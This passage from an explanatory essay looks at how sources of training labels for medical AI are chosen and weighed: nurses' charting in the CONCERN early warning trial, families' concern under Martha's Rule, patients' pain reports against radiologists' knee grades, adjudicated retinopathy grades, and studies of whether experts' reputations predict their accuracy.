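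Suppose a nurse is looking after a man who is slightly paler than he was this morning and needs a little more oxygen. Her unit's policy is to take vital signs every six hours, but she starts taking his every two. His heart rate is usually around 90 and is now near 60, so she withholds his scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the extra checks and the withheld dose as examples of the behaviour that the system detects. Both appear in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at what nurses document there, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a 2021 paper on the method.

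In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) used 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019 to learn which of these traces matter. Their model uses 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the following 24. It is made up of decision trees, which are chains of simple questions such as whether the nurse took more than eight blood pressure readings. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The model's inputs also include timing, such as whether a nurse checked a patient at an hour when nurses seldom do.

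On a ward, the system processes the latest 24 hours of each patient's records every hour and puts a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers see the icon on the patient list when they log in, and can click it to see which factors produced the score. A doctor can therefore see that a nurse is treating a patient differently without having spoken to her.

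The model's input is the nurses' behaviour, and nobody asks them for predictions. The labels are events in the hospital's records rather than a rater's judgments. If nurses often check some kinds of patient purely out of routine, those checks will predict little, and training will give them little weight. The developers don't have to decide in advance how far to trust the nurses, because the outcomes determine it.

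The model is only as good as its training labels, and some of those depend on staff decisions. Rossetti and colleagues list five events that counted as deterioration in training: cardiac arrest, a rapid response call, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), transfer to intensive care, and death. The 2025 account leaves out rapid response calls. Staff decide when to make these calls and when to transfer patients, and they often do so because a nurse is worried. Even the trial's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. So the model may have learned, in part, that patients are more likely to be transferred when their nurses are worried.

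Martin-Loeches and Cai describe the same circularity in models that read clinical notes. They recommend predicting physical changes that documentation can't create, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. Death and cardiac arrest are also less exposed to the problem than transfers, but they are rarer, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

### The trial in 74 hospital units

Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in 74 units of four hospitals in the northeastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue usual care. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

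| First event in the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.42%) | 1,578 (5.66%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) |
| None of these, discharged alive | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) |

The crude death rates differ by 0.40 percentage points, which gives a number needed to treat (the number of stays for each death avoided) of about 248. But the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units to the other group's 9, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found a hazard ratio of 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), meaning that at any point in the stay, a patient's risk of dying was about 36% lower where staff could see the icon. Applying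 this ratio to the usual-care death rate gives a number needed to treat of about 295.

These figures count only some of the deaths. The five rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay appears once, under whichever event came first. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counts as a transfer. Since the icon increased transfers (adjusted hazard ratio 1.249), it could have moved some deaths out of the first row without preventing them.

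The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than the icon group would otherwise have had. Relabelling could explain the whole benefit only if nearly every extra transferred patient died, which is implausible, but it may explain part of the benefit. Comparing all deaths, whatever came before them, would remove the doubt.

CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus and a partner in the trial, treats the extra transfers as a good sign in *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*. On that reading, staff noticed sooner that patients were getting worse and sent them to intensive care in time. The lower death rate makes this plausible. The extra transfers also show contamination, because the icon caused some of the events the system was built to predict. If a hospital retrained the model on records from units with the icon, transfers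 the icon prompted would count as correct predictions, and deaths it prevented would count as false alarms.

Nurses might also chart differently once they know a computer is monitoring their charting. The team anticipated this and planned to update the model every three months. But after checking its performance at the first site, they decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout.

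The trial compared the system with usual care, not nurses with doctors, so it can't show that nurses are the better judges. No unit got an identical icon driven by vital signs alone, so some of the benefit may have come from showing the whole team any coloured warning. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, notes that warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results, which is an indirect reason to think the nurses' information contributed. The trial does at least suggest that nurses had noticed things their colleagues would have acted on if they had known.

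### How much nurses' records add

A newer study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating what nurses' information adds. It used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients, from a database covering 208 American hospitals, to try to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Transfers and rapid response calls did not count as positive cases, so a worried nurse could not produce one simply by calling for help.

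Wan and colleagues compared three sources of information. The first was a standard score based on blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The second was how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation over 24 hours, whatever the readings were. The third combined the two. The main measure was the F-measure, a kind of average that is high only when both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of deteriorations that the model catches are high.

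| | Vital signs | Recording frequency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deteriorations caught | 24% | 23% | 28% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| F-measure | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C statistic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

How often nurses took readings was about as informative as the readings themselves, and a model that combined the two did better than either. But it still missed nearly three quarters of the deteriorations, and about three quarters of its alarms were false.

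The comparison with vital signs is not entirely fair, because Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on patient data but used a fixed rule for vital signs that raises an alarm above a certain score. Part of the combined model's advantage over that rule may come from training rather than from the nurses. Recording frequency is also an imperfect sign of worry, because doctors' orders or unit policy may require more frequent checks for sicker patients. The model was simpler than CONCERN because the database had no times of day.

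*Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, a 2026 study of heart attack patients, found a similar gain. Adding information from nurses' charting raised the C statistic for predicting bad outcomes in hospital from 0.71 to 0.76, an increase the paper calls clinically modest.

Another way to compare nurses with doctors is to train one model on what nurses write and another on what doctors write. Huang, Gray and colleagues (2021) did this in *Using nursing notes to improve clinical outcome prediction in intensive care patients*, with notes from 6,521 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Their models used counts of common words from a patient's first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital or spend at least a week in intensive care. The C statistic was 0.826 for nurses' notes, 0.796 for physicians' notes and 0.839 for both together.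 The physicians had written about twice as many words per patient, so the nurses' advantage did not come from writing more.

That advantage depends on the type of model. The figures above come from boosted decision trees, which CONCERN also uses. With logistic regression, a simpler method, nurses' notes scored 0.795 and physicians' notes 0.793, and the two combined still did better, at 0.815. The test set held only about 650 admissions, so even the larger gap, from the boosted trees, could be due to chance. The most reliable result is that the two kinds of notes contain partly different information.

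Some of that information records a decision to let the patient die, rather than a nurse's foresight. One of the strongest predictors in the nurses' notes was "cmo", short for "comfort measures only", which means that the team has stopped trying to prolong the patient's life.

The tone of nurses' notes adds little to what hospitals already measure. Martin-Loeches and Cai describe a study of 27,477 intensive care patients in which adding the notes' average tone to a model based on severity of illness raised its C statistic only from 0.809 to 0.819. They argue that researchers have used notes to predict the wrong thing, because a note is better evidence of a patient's current condition than of whether he will be alive in a month. Models that search notes for signs of current illness have done much better. In one system for detecting sepsis, 73% of the chosen predictors came from notes.

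Martin-Loeches and Cai would score nurses' and doctors' notes separately and report any disagreement, because the nurse was often worried and the doctor reassured before a failure to get help. They would also leave the writer's rank out of the model unless developers can specifically justify including it. They warn that a model that weights senior doctors' notes more heavily is learning "institutional hierarchy rather than clinical concern".

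### Families' concern and Martha's Rule

A patient's family may watch him more closely than any nurse can, and they know what he is like when he is well. Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bicycle and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. The inquest found that staff had failed to respond to her family's concerns, according to the study plan *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule*. Martha's Rule, the policy that followed, gives patients, families and staff in England a helpline to call when they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. *Patient and family activated escalation systems*, a 2026 review, also traces comparable schemes in Australia and the United States to families who campaigned after an avoidable death.

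The National Health Service began Martha's Rule at 143 pilot sites in 2024. A year later it extended the scheme to all 210 acute inpatient sites, as announced in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025). The government added maternity services in June 2026, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives March 2028 as the deadline for emergency departments.

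The helplines took 12,301 calls in their first 18 months, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Of these, 4,047 (33%) helped identify a patient who was rapidly getting worse. Treatment changed for 2,310 patients, of whom 524 moved to a higher level of care. The route for relatives and carers accounted for 72% of calls up to March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

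That 33% can't be directly compared with the 77% for the Mayo Clinic's nurses as a measure of accuracy, because families usually call after raising a concern with staff and getting no satisfactory answer, so the helpline never receives the cases that staff handled well. The calls that succeed are ones where the usual system was failing. Hospital staff made about a thousand of the calls, which suggests that proximity isn't always enough to get a professional heard either.

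The NHS figures show that relatives sometimes notice a deterioration that staff have missed or failed to act on. That is a good reason to have a clinician look at the patient, but it doesn't establish how much weight a developer should give a parent's judgment as a label. The figures can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because they don't include how many worried families didn't call or how many patients got worse without anyone in the family noticing. The changes in treatment also aren't an independent check on the families' judgment, since the calls prompted them.

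Parents also have an unusual kind of proximity. A mother has seen her child on thousands of ordinary days and will notice when he isn't himself, but she has probably never watched sepsis develop. A ward nurse has seen many patients deteriorate but may have met this child only an hour ago. A model could use the mother's report as CONCERN uses nurses' charting, as an input weighted according to what happened to other children whose parents were worried.

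Martha's Rule also requires hospitals to ask patients about their condition at least once a day. One way is a five-point question about whether they feel better or worse than the last time someone asked. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*, a 2026 paper, describes an earlier test of the question with 103 patients. When patients felt worse, their wellness ratings correlated with a standard vital-sign score taken two to six hours later, and again at 24 hours. The test was small, and a correlation with vital signs doesn't show that the ratings predict who will need intensive care. But the daily question goes to every patient, including those who feel fine, so hospitals that record the answers could work out how often patients are right and how often they miss something.

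## Patients' pain reports and specialists' grades as training labels

Only the patient can report some outcomes, such as pain. Developers can train a knee X-ray model to predict either the grade a radiologist would give or the pain the patient feels. A 2021 *Nature Medicine* study, with Emma Pierson as lead author, compared these two measures on the same images.

### Predicting pain from an X-ray

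Pierson's team wanted to know why Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Stress or something else outside the knee could be adding to their pain, or their knees could be in worse condition in ways the standard X-ray grade leaves out.

That standard is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). Radiologists assign it by looking for features such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, working with white British patients.

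The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson's team used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Patients answered a questionnaire about how often the knee hurt and how much it hurt during particular movements, which gave a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than other patients on average, a large gap given the standard deviation of 16.2.

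The team trained a neural network on about 25,000 of these observations, mainly to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. The network also had to reproduce 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, so their judgments still had some influence on what it learned.

The researchers then tested the network on 1,295 other patients. They fitted the equation

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

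where group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and severity is either the radiologists' grade or the network's score. The number b is the gap in pain that remains between patients whose knees are equally bad by that measure. They did the same for income and education.

| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
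| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The radiologists' grade accounted for about 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) and the network's score for about 43% (33% to 56%).

You would expect a network trained on pain to predict pain better than a grade that describes bone, so the more interesting result is that the X-rays contained information about pain that the specialists' scale omits. The network's score predicted pain just as strongly after the team adjusted for the features radiologists already record, so the network had not simply found a better way to weigh those features. Among patients who started with the same pain, a score one standard deviation worse also predicted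 about 50% higher odds of severe pain at a later visit.

Some descriptions of the study claim too much. In *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, study co-author Jure Leskovec says the team showed that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". But the network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and left 57% of the racial gap in pain unexplained. In the paper, the team is more careful and acknowledges that it could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

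### Mood, race and the clinic's equipment

A patient's pain report also reflects mood, expectations and other illnesses. The network can learn these influences only if they leave a trace in the X-ray; otherwise they make the labels noisier. If two patients have identical X-rays and one reports more pain because he is depressed, the network receives the same input for both and can only predict something in between.

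The network can learn influences on pain that show on an X-ray. For example, heavier people have more knee pain, and their weight probably shows on the image. The team adjusted for weight, age, sex, smoking, drinking, past knee injuries, the clinic and several other things. The link between the network's score and pain weakened by about a fifth but remained strong. This check is incomplete because the team did not adjust for depression or pain elsewhere in the body.

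Comparing a patient's two knees controls for mood more directly, because mood and expectations can't easily explain why one knee hurts and the other doesn't. Chang and colleagues trained a network on MRI scans of people with one painful knee and one painless one. The review *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* reports a C statistic of 0.808 for the network and notes that most of the regions it associated with pain showed inflammation and fluid in the joint. This supports the idea that scans contain information about pain, though it doesn't explain the racial gap.

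A harder problem is that Pierson's network may have recognised patients' race. Neural networks can do this from chest X-rays and other scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes. If the network predicted more pain for Black patients for that reason alone, adjusting for its score would shrink the racial gap without revealing anything about their knees. The team showed that the score predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so the network had learned more than race. But part of the 43% could still come from recognising race.

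Another of the team's experiments helps to estimate how much. When they removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly 20%. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times. The team concluded that diverse training data matter, which is plausible, but removing Black patients also prevents the network from learning to link race with pain, which would produce the same drop. About 20% is therefore a more cautious estimate than 43%, and it is still twice the grade's share.

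Networks can also pick up on differences between clinics. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which clinic had taken an X-ray in this same collection. If one clinic's patients are in more pain, recognising its equipment helps a network predict pain. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, illustrated the problem by training networks on the same collection to predict which patients avoid beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports C statistics of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers had little success removing such shortcuts because a network prevented from using one would find another.

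Pierson's team had partly guarded against this by retraining the network on four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth, repeating the process for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the site left out of training, compared with 7% for the grade. Equipment at the training sites can't easily explain that result. The later work on shortcuts makes the exact share less certain, but it doesn't overturn the main finding that the grade misses something.

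The study also doesn't show that patients are better raters than radiologists. The patients never looked at the X-rays, and nobody asked the radiologists to predict pain. The study changed the network's training target from the radiologists' grades to the patients' pain reports.

### Specialists who discussed their disagreements

Developers improved their labels for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, by relying more on specialists. Doctors grade the disease from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-level scale, from no disease through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, when abnormal new vessels grow. The earliest signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss or confuse with small bleeds.

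In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade each photograph independently. The specialists then reviewed every photograph with any disagreement, commenting separately and meeting in live sessions until all three accepted one grade, a procedure called adjudication. Three ophthalmologists without the extra training in retinal disease graded the test photographs separately.

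| Grader | Share of moderate or worse disease found |
|---|---|
| Three ophthalmologists, individually | 75%, 75% and 76% |
| Majority vote of the ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Three retina specialists, individually | 75%, 74% and 82% |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 88% |
| The specialists' agreed grade | 100%, by definition |

Individually, two of the three specialists did no better than the ophthalmologists, even though the specialists had helped set the standard. Pooling votes helped both groups more than extra training seems to have helped any one person. Discussion then caught cases that voting had missed. Of the 210 photographs that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse, their majority vote had graded 25 too low, including 22 as showing no disease.

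Through the discussions, the specialists also learned to recognise specks of dust on the lens that looked like microaneurysms, and they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. All three said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

Discussion can also let a persuasive specialist sway the others. One specialist's original grades matched the final consensus as closely as the majority vote did, while the other two specialists' grades matched it less well. That specialist may have been the best grader or the most convincing one, and there is no way to tell which without an independent outcome.

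The C statistic for detecting moderate or worse disease, measured against the agreed grades, rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one, which performed about as well as individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. Better labels don't account for the whole increase, because the new model also had more training images, higher-resolution images and a newer design. Higher resolution alone raised the earlier model's score to 0.960. The new model also didn't learn directly from the agreed grades. Its 1.6 million training images had ordinary grades, and the developers used 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as image resolution.

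The best evidence for adjudication comes from Krause and colleagues, who measured detection of mild or worse disease against both majority votes and adjudicated grades. Raising the image resolution improved the C statistic by only about 0.01 against majority votes, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the smaller images and about seven in the larger ones. Majority voting had missed many microaneurysms, so a model that found them was probably marked wrong for correct detections. For moderate disease, however, the gain from higher resolution was slightly larger against majority votes, so adjudication didn't always make improvements easier to see.

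### An experience and a visible sign

Patients know how much their knees hurt, and medical training doesn't qualify a radiologist to overrule them. A microaneurysm is a visible sign that a patient with diabetes can't feel and wouldn't recognise in a photograph. Training helps a person see it, and three specialists can correct mistakes through discussion because they can all examine the same spot, whereas discussion can't settle which of two patients has the more painful knee.

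The choice of rater therefore depends on what the label is meant to measure. Kelli Allen, who researches osteoarthritis pain and was not involved in Pierson's study, said in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that patients' reports will always be the best measure of pain. That does not make patients authorities on whether a ligament is torn. A surgeon considering a knee replacement needs to know about both the pain and the damage, so a useful system may need both kinds of label.

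Doctors grade retinopathy because it can cause blindness, but Krause and colleagues had no record of who later lost their sight. Their model's score of 0.986 measures its agreement with three specialists. The retinopathy scale could leave out something important, just as the knee grade left out information about pain. Finding out would require training a model on patients' later vision and checking whether it predicts vision loss better than the agreed grades do.

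### Later knee and eye models

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends that developers predict objective outcomes or patients' own reports where possible, citing Pierson's study. It argues that treating clinicians' assessments as the truth limits a model to their level. *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases* (2024) illustrates that limit with a knee-grading tool whose accuracy did not differ significantly from that of senior radiologists. A tool that copies their grades could not be expected to do much better.

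Other developers have used recorded events, as CONCERN did. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* trained a model to predict whether a patient would have a knee replaced. Surgery is easy to verify, but it depends on doctors' decisions as well as on the knee. In Pierson's data, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than others, and a model trained on operations could learn to treat that difference as a difference in medical need.

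Newer records suggest that the mismatch between pain and treatment persists. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients at a large American health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had much worse pain than their X-rays would suggest, and their median pain scores averaged 8.1 out of 10. Black patients made up 54% of that group but only 29% of a group with more joint damage and much less pain. The group in more pain was less likely to get a knee replacement at any given time, even after adjustment for grade and pain. This doesn't establish that surgery would have helped them, and Pierson's team hadn't tested that either. They calculated that using the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible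 for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they assumed that the score was a sound basis for operating.

Methods for collecting specialists' grades have developed too. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) tested a system that passes a disputed photograph from one specialist to the next until they agree, so they don't have to meet. *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* avoided disputes about the boundaries between grades by asking experts to rank images from mildest to most severe. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' rankings was 0.87 for an eye disease of premature babies and 0.89 for knee osteoarthritis. Models can also improve specialists' grading. In an experiment described in the trade publication Ophthalmology 360, readers' accuracy on moderate or worse retinopathy rose from 79% to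 88% when they could see a model's grades.

Adjudication remains expensive, so developers still use it sparingly. In a 2026 contest run by the Radiological Society of North America, only 58 of the 4,407 knee MRI scans supplied for training had adjudicated labels. The rest came with the report a radiologist had written for the patient's doctor. Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, compared a language model's reading of the reports with the adjudicated labels. The reports mentioned 23 of the 24 tears the experts found in one major ligament, but only 18 of the 35 cases of excess fluid in the joint. In 13 of the other 17 cases, the report stated there was none. Radiologists made both sets of judgments, but they write reports to answer a referring doctor's question and may leave out whatever doesn't bear on it.

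Combining the reports with an image model's predictions brought the labels closer to the experts', raising the average C statistic from 0.892 to 0.927. But a model trained on the combined labels scored 0.872 on the contest's hidden test, while a model trained on the reports alone scored slightly higher, at 0.877. Kooklan also adjusted predictions according to how often reports from each type of scanner mentioned a finding, which improved agreement with the reports but not with the experts. The comparison is imprecise because only 58 scans had expert labels, but a developer who could check only against the reports would have counted the adjustment as progress.

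## Scientists' reputations and the accuracy of their answers

Doctors and nurses differ in training, duties and time with the patient as well as in rank, so the hospital studies can't show how well rank alone predicts accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested status more directly by having scientists rate one another and then asking everyone the same factual questions, whose answers the researchers already knew.

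They tested what they call the social expectation hypothesis, the belief that more experienced, better qualified and more highly regarded experts give better answers. If it is true, scientists should agree about who the best experts are, and their ratings should rise with experience, publications and qualifications. Above all, the people they rate highly should make smaller errors.

### Six workshops in Australia and New Zealand

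The team ran six workshops in 2010 for professionals in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. The groups had 13 to 25 members, and 123 people gave answers. Some were relative novices, while others had decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

Participants first introduced themselves to the group, summarising their training, experience and current role. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on questions about the workshop's topic. The measure of a person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

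The researchers then asked five to ten questions, taken from sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished experimental results. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they were that the range contained the truth. A facilitator then showed the group everyone's answers and led a discussion of the differences, and participants answered again in private. In two workshops, half the participants saw the other answers but didn't discuss them, and excluding these participants made no important difference to the results.

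### How the researchers scored an answer

The questions asked for different kinds of quantity, so the researchers had to put all the errors on one scale. They used the average log-ratio error. For each question, they rescaled the answers so that the lowest value in the group became 0 and the highest became 1, counting the true answer as one of the values. If *r* is the rescaled guess and *x* is the rescaled truth, the error on that question is

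error = | log₁₀( (r + 1) / (x + 1) ) |

A person's score is the average of these errors over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is about 0.30.

Suppose a group estimates how many of 10,000 imported plants carry a certain fungus. The true answer is 40, and the guesses run from 20 to 120. A guess of 70 is rescaled to (70 − 20)/100 = 0.5, and the truth to (40 − 20)/100 = 0.2. The error is log₁₀(1.5/1.2), or 0.097. A guess of 120 has an error of log₁₀(2/1.2), or 0.222.

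One drawback is that a single wild guess changes everyone's score. If the highest guess had been 1,020 instead of 120, the guess of 70 would have an error of only 0.013, although it is no closer to the truth. All the sensible guesses would get nearly the same score, so the question would barely show which of the people who made them were more accurate.

With so few questions, luck must also account for a good part of each person's score, and this moves any measured correlation towards zero. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.5 between status and accuracy would show up as about 0.35. Burgman and colleagues don't estimate the size of this effect.

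### Agreement about who the experts were

Participants largely agreed about one another's standing. Across all six workshops, people's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them. In two of the workshops, most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person, and the correlations were still 0.68 and 0.85.

Peer ratings followed seniority more closely than anything else the researchers recorded. They correlated with years of experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84), but their correlations with number of publications and with qualifications were each significant in only two. In some groups nearly everyone had a postgraduate degree, so qualifications couldn't have distinguished people much.

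This kind of agreement could easily mislead a developer who is recruiting raters. If twenty people hear the same introductions and all assume that long experience means accuracy, they will agree with one another whether or not the assumption is right. Asking candidates how expert they are wouldn't add much, since their answers would mostly match what their colleagues think. The main difference was that people rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did, and junior people were the most modest.

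### Reputation and error

The correlations below are between peer rating and error, so a negative number means that higher-status people were more accurate. The last column shows how large a correlation would have to be to be statistically significant in a group of that size.

| Workshop topic | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
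| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.53 |

None of the twelve correlations is significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that "ranks are a poor guide to actual performance". But five of the six correlations after discussion are negative, as the social expectation hypothesis predicts. The one from the risk analysis workshop narrowly missed significance (−0.441, against a threshold of −0.444). With groups this small, the tests could detect only fairly strong relationships, and even a true correlation as large as the figure in the last column would reach significance only about half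 the time.

Across the six workshops, the average correlation between ratings and errors after discussion, weighted by group size, is about −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.01. Before discussion it is almost the same, at −0.19. If ratings and errors both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.18 means that the more respected of two randomly chosen participants would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. At the −0.36 end of the interval, the figure would be 62%.

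Reputation was therefore probably a weak guide to accuracy in these workshops, though the data don't show that it was no guide at all. A developer who chose raters by reputation would do only slightly better than one who chose at random, at least among people who all have relevant training. The workshops included no lay people, and Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do.

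Results in both workshops changed between rounds, but with 13 people in one group and 21 in the other, both changes could be chance. In the frog workshop, several of the most experienced people improved a lot once the group had clarified the questions, so they may have known more than their first answers showed. In the quarantine workshop, the correlation moved the other way, from −0.39 to 0.12.

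### The group's average against its most respected member

Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. After discussion, the group's average answer was generally at least as accurate as the most respected member's. The exception was the risk analysis workshop, where the most respected member was the second most accurate and slightly beat the group's average answer.

The comparison favours the group, though, because it uses the group's average after discussion but the most respected person's answers from before, when that person hadn't heard anyone else's reasons. Some of the group's advantage must come from the discussion, so a fairer test would have used everyone's second answers.

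Averaging helps by itself because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the fungus example, guesses of 20 and 70 are both far off, but their average is 45, close to the true answer of 40. Averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

Burgman and colleagues also report that every group contained at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and that nobody could identify that person from peer ratings. Their advice to find such people with test questions is sensible, but when 20 people answer eight questions, somebody will look consistently accurate by luck.

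### Academics, students and online workers

The life scientists estimated facts about the natural world, whereas DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied how well people predict behavior in an experiment. Online volunteers pressed the A and B keys as fast as they could under 15 arrangements, some of which offered payment by results while others used psychological motivation. According to Chicago Booth's *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*, the forecasters were 208 academics who study decision making and several hundred students and other nonexperts, including online workers.

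Among the academics, accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience with this kind of setting. This is stronger evidence than the workshops provide, because with 208 people a correlation of only about 0.14 would be significant. A simple test would have had about a 74% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.18, the figure from the workshops. However, everyone in this sample had already qualified as an academic expert, so status varied less than in Burgman's workshops, which makes any effect of status harder to detect.

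DellaVigna and Pope found that the academics, as a group, predicted how much people would press the keys more accurately than the nonexperts did. But the academics' forecasts were no better at putting the arrangements in the right order, from least to most effective.

Both can be true. Suppose three arrangements lead to 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 key presses. A student who predicts 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 is off by 400 each time but ranks them correctly. A professor who predicts 1,950, 1,900 and 2,150 is off by at most 100 but puts the first two in the wrong order.

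The distinction matters for AI feedback because a rater who picks the better of two answers only has to get the order right, while a rater who gives scores also has to get the level right. If the result also holds for AI feedback, academics would be more useful to a developer who wants scores than to one who wants comparisons. This hypothesis needs testing, because predicting key presses is very different from grading a chatbot.

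As in the workshops, the average was more accurate than nearly every individual, beating all but about eight of the 208 academics' forecasts (96%). Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad predicting test results* reports that the experimental results they were forecasting stayed similar in follow-up experiments, in which DellaVigna and Pope recruited different kinds of volunteers or replaced the key pressing with a coding exercise.

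### Forecasts of a hundred research projects

A single experiment might suit some forecasters by chance. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post their studies so that others can predict the findings. More than 4,700 forecasters, by the site's count, made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

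Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but people with expertise in a project's field were no more accurate than other forecasters. Both findings agree with the 2018 study and are based on far more questions. Some people were reliably more accurate than others across projects, but their field didn't predict which ones.

People who had made repeated forecasts were not generally more accurate than others, but a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was. The platform pays its panel members and recruited academic researchers for the panel, so the panel's advantage may come from effort or selection rather than practice.

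Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate. In the 2018 study, however, confidence was one of the few things that helped predict accuracy, and confident doctors in Philadelphia made much better predictions than hesitant ones. Developers therefore have to check, for each kind of task, whether to give more weight to confident raters.

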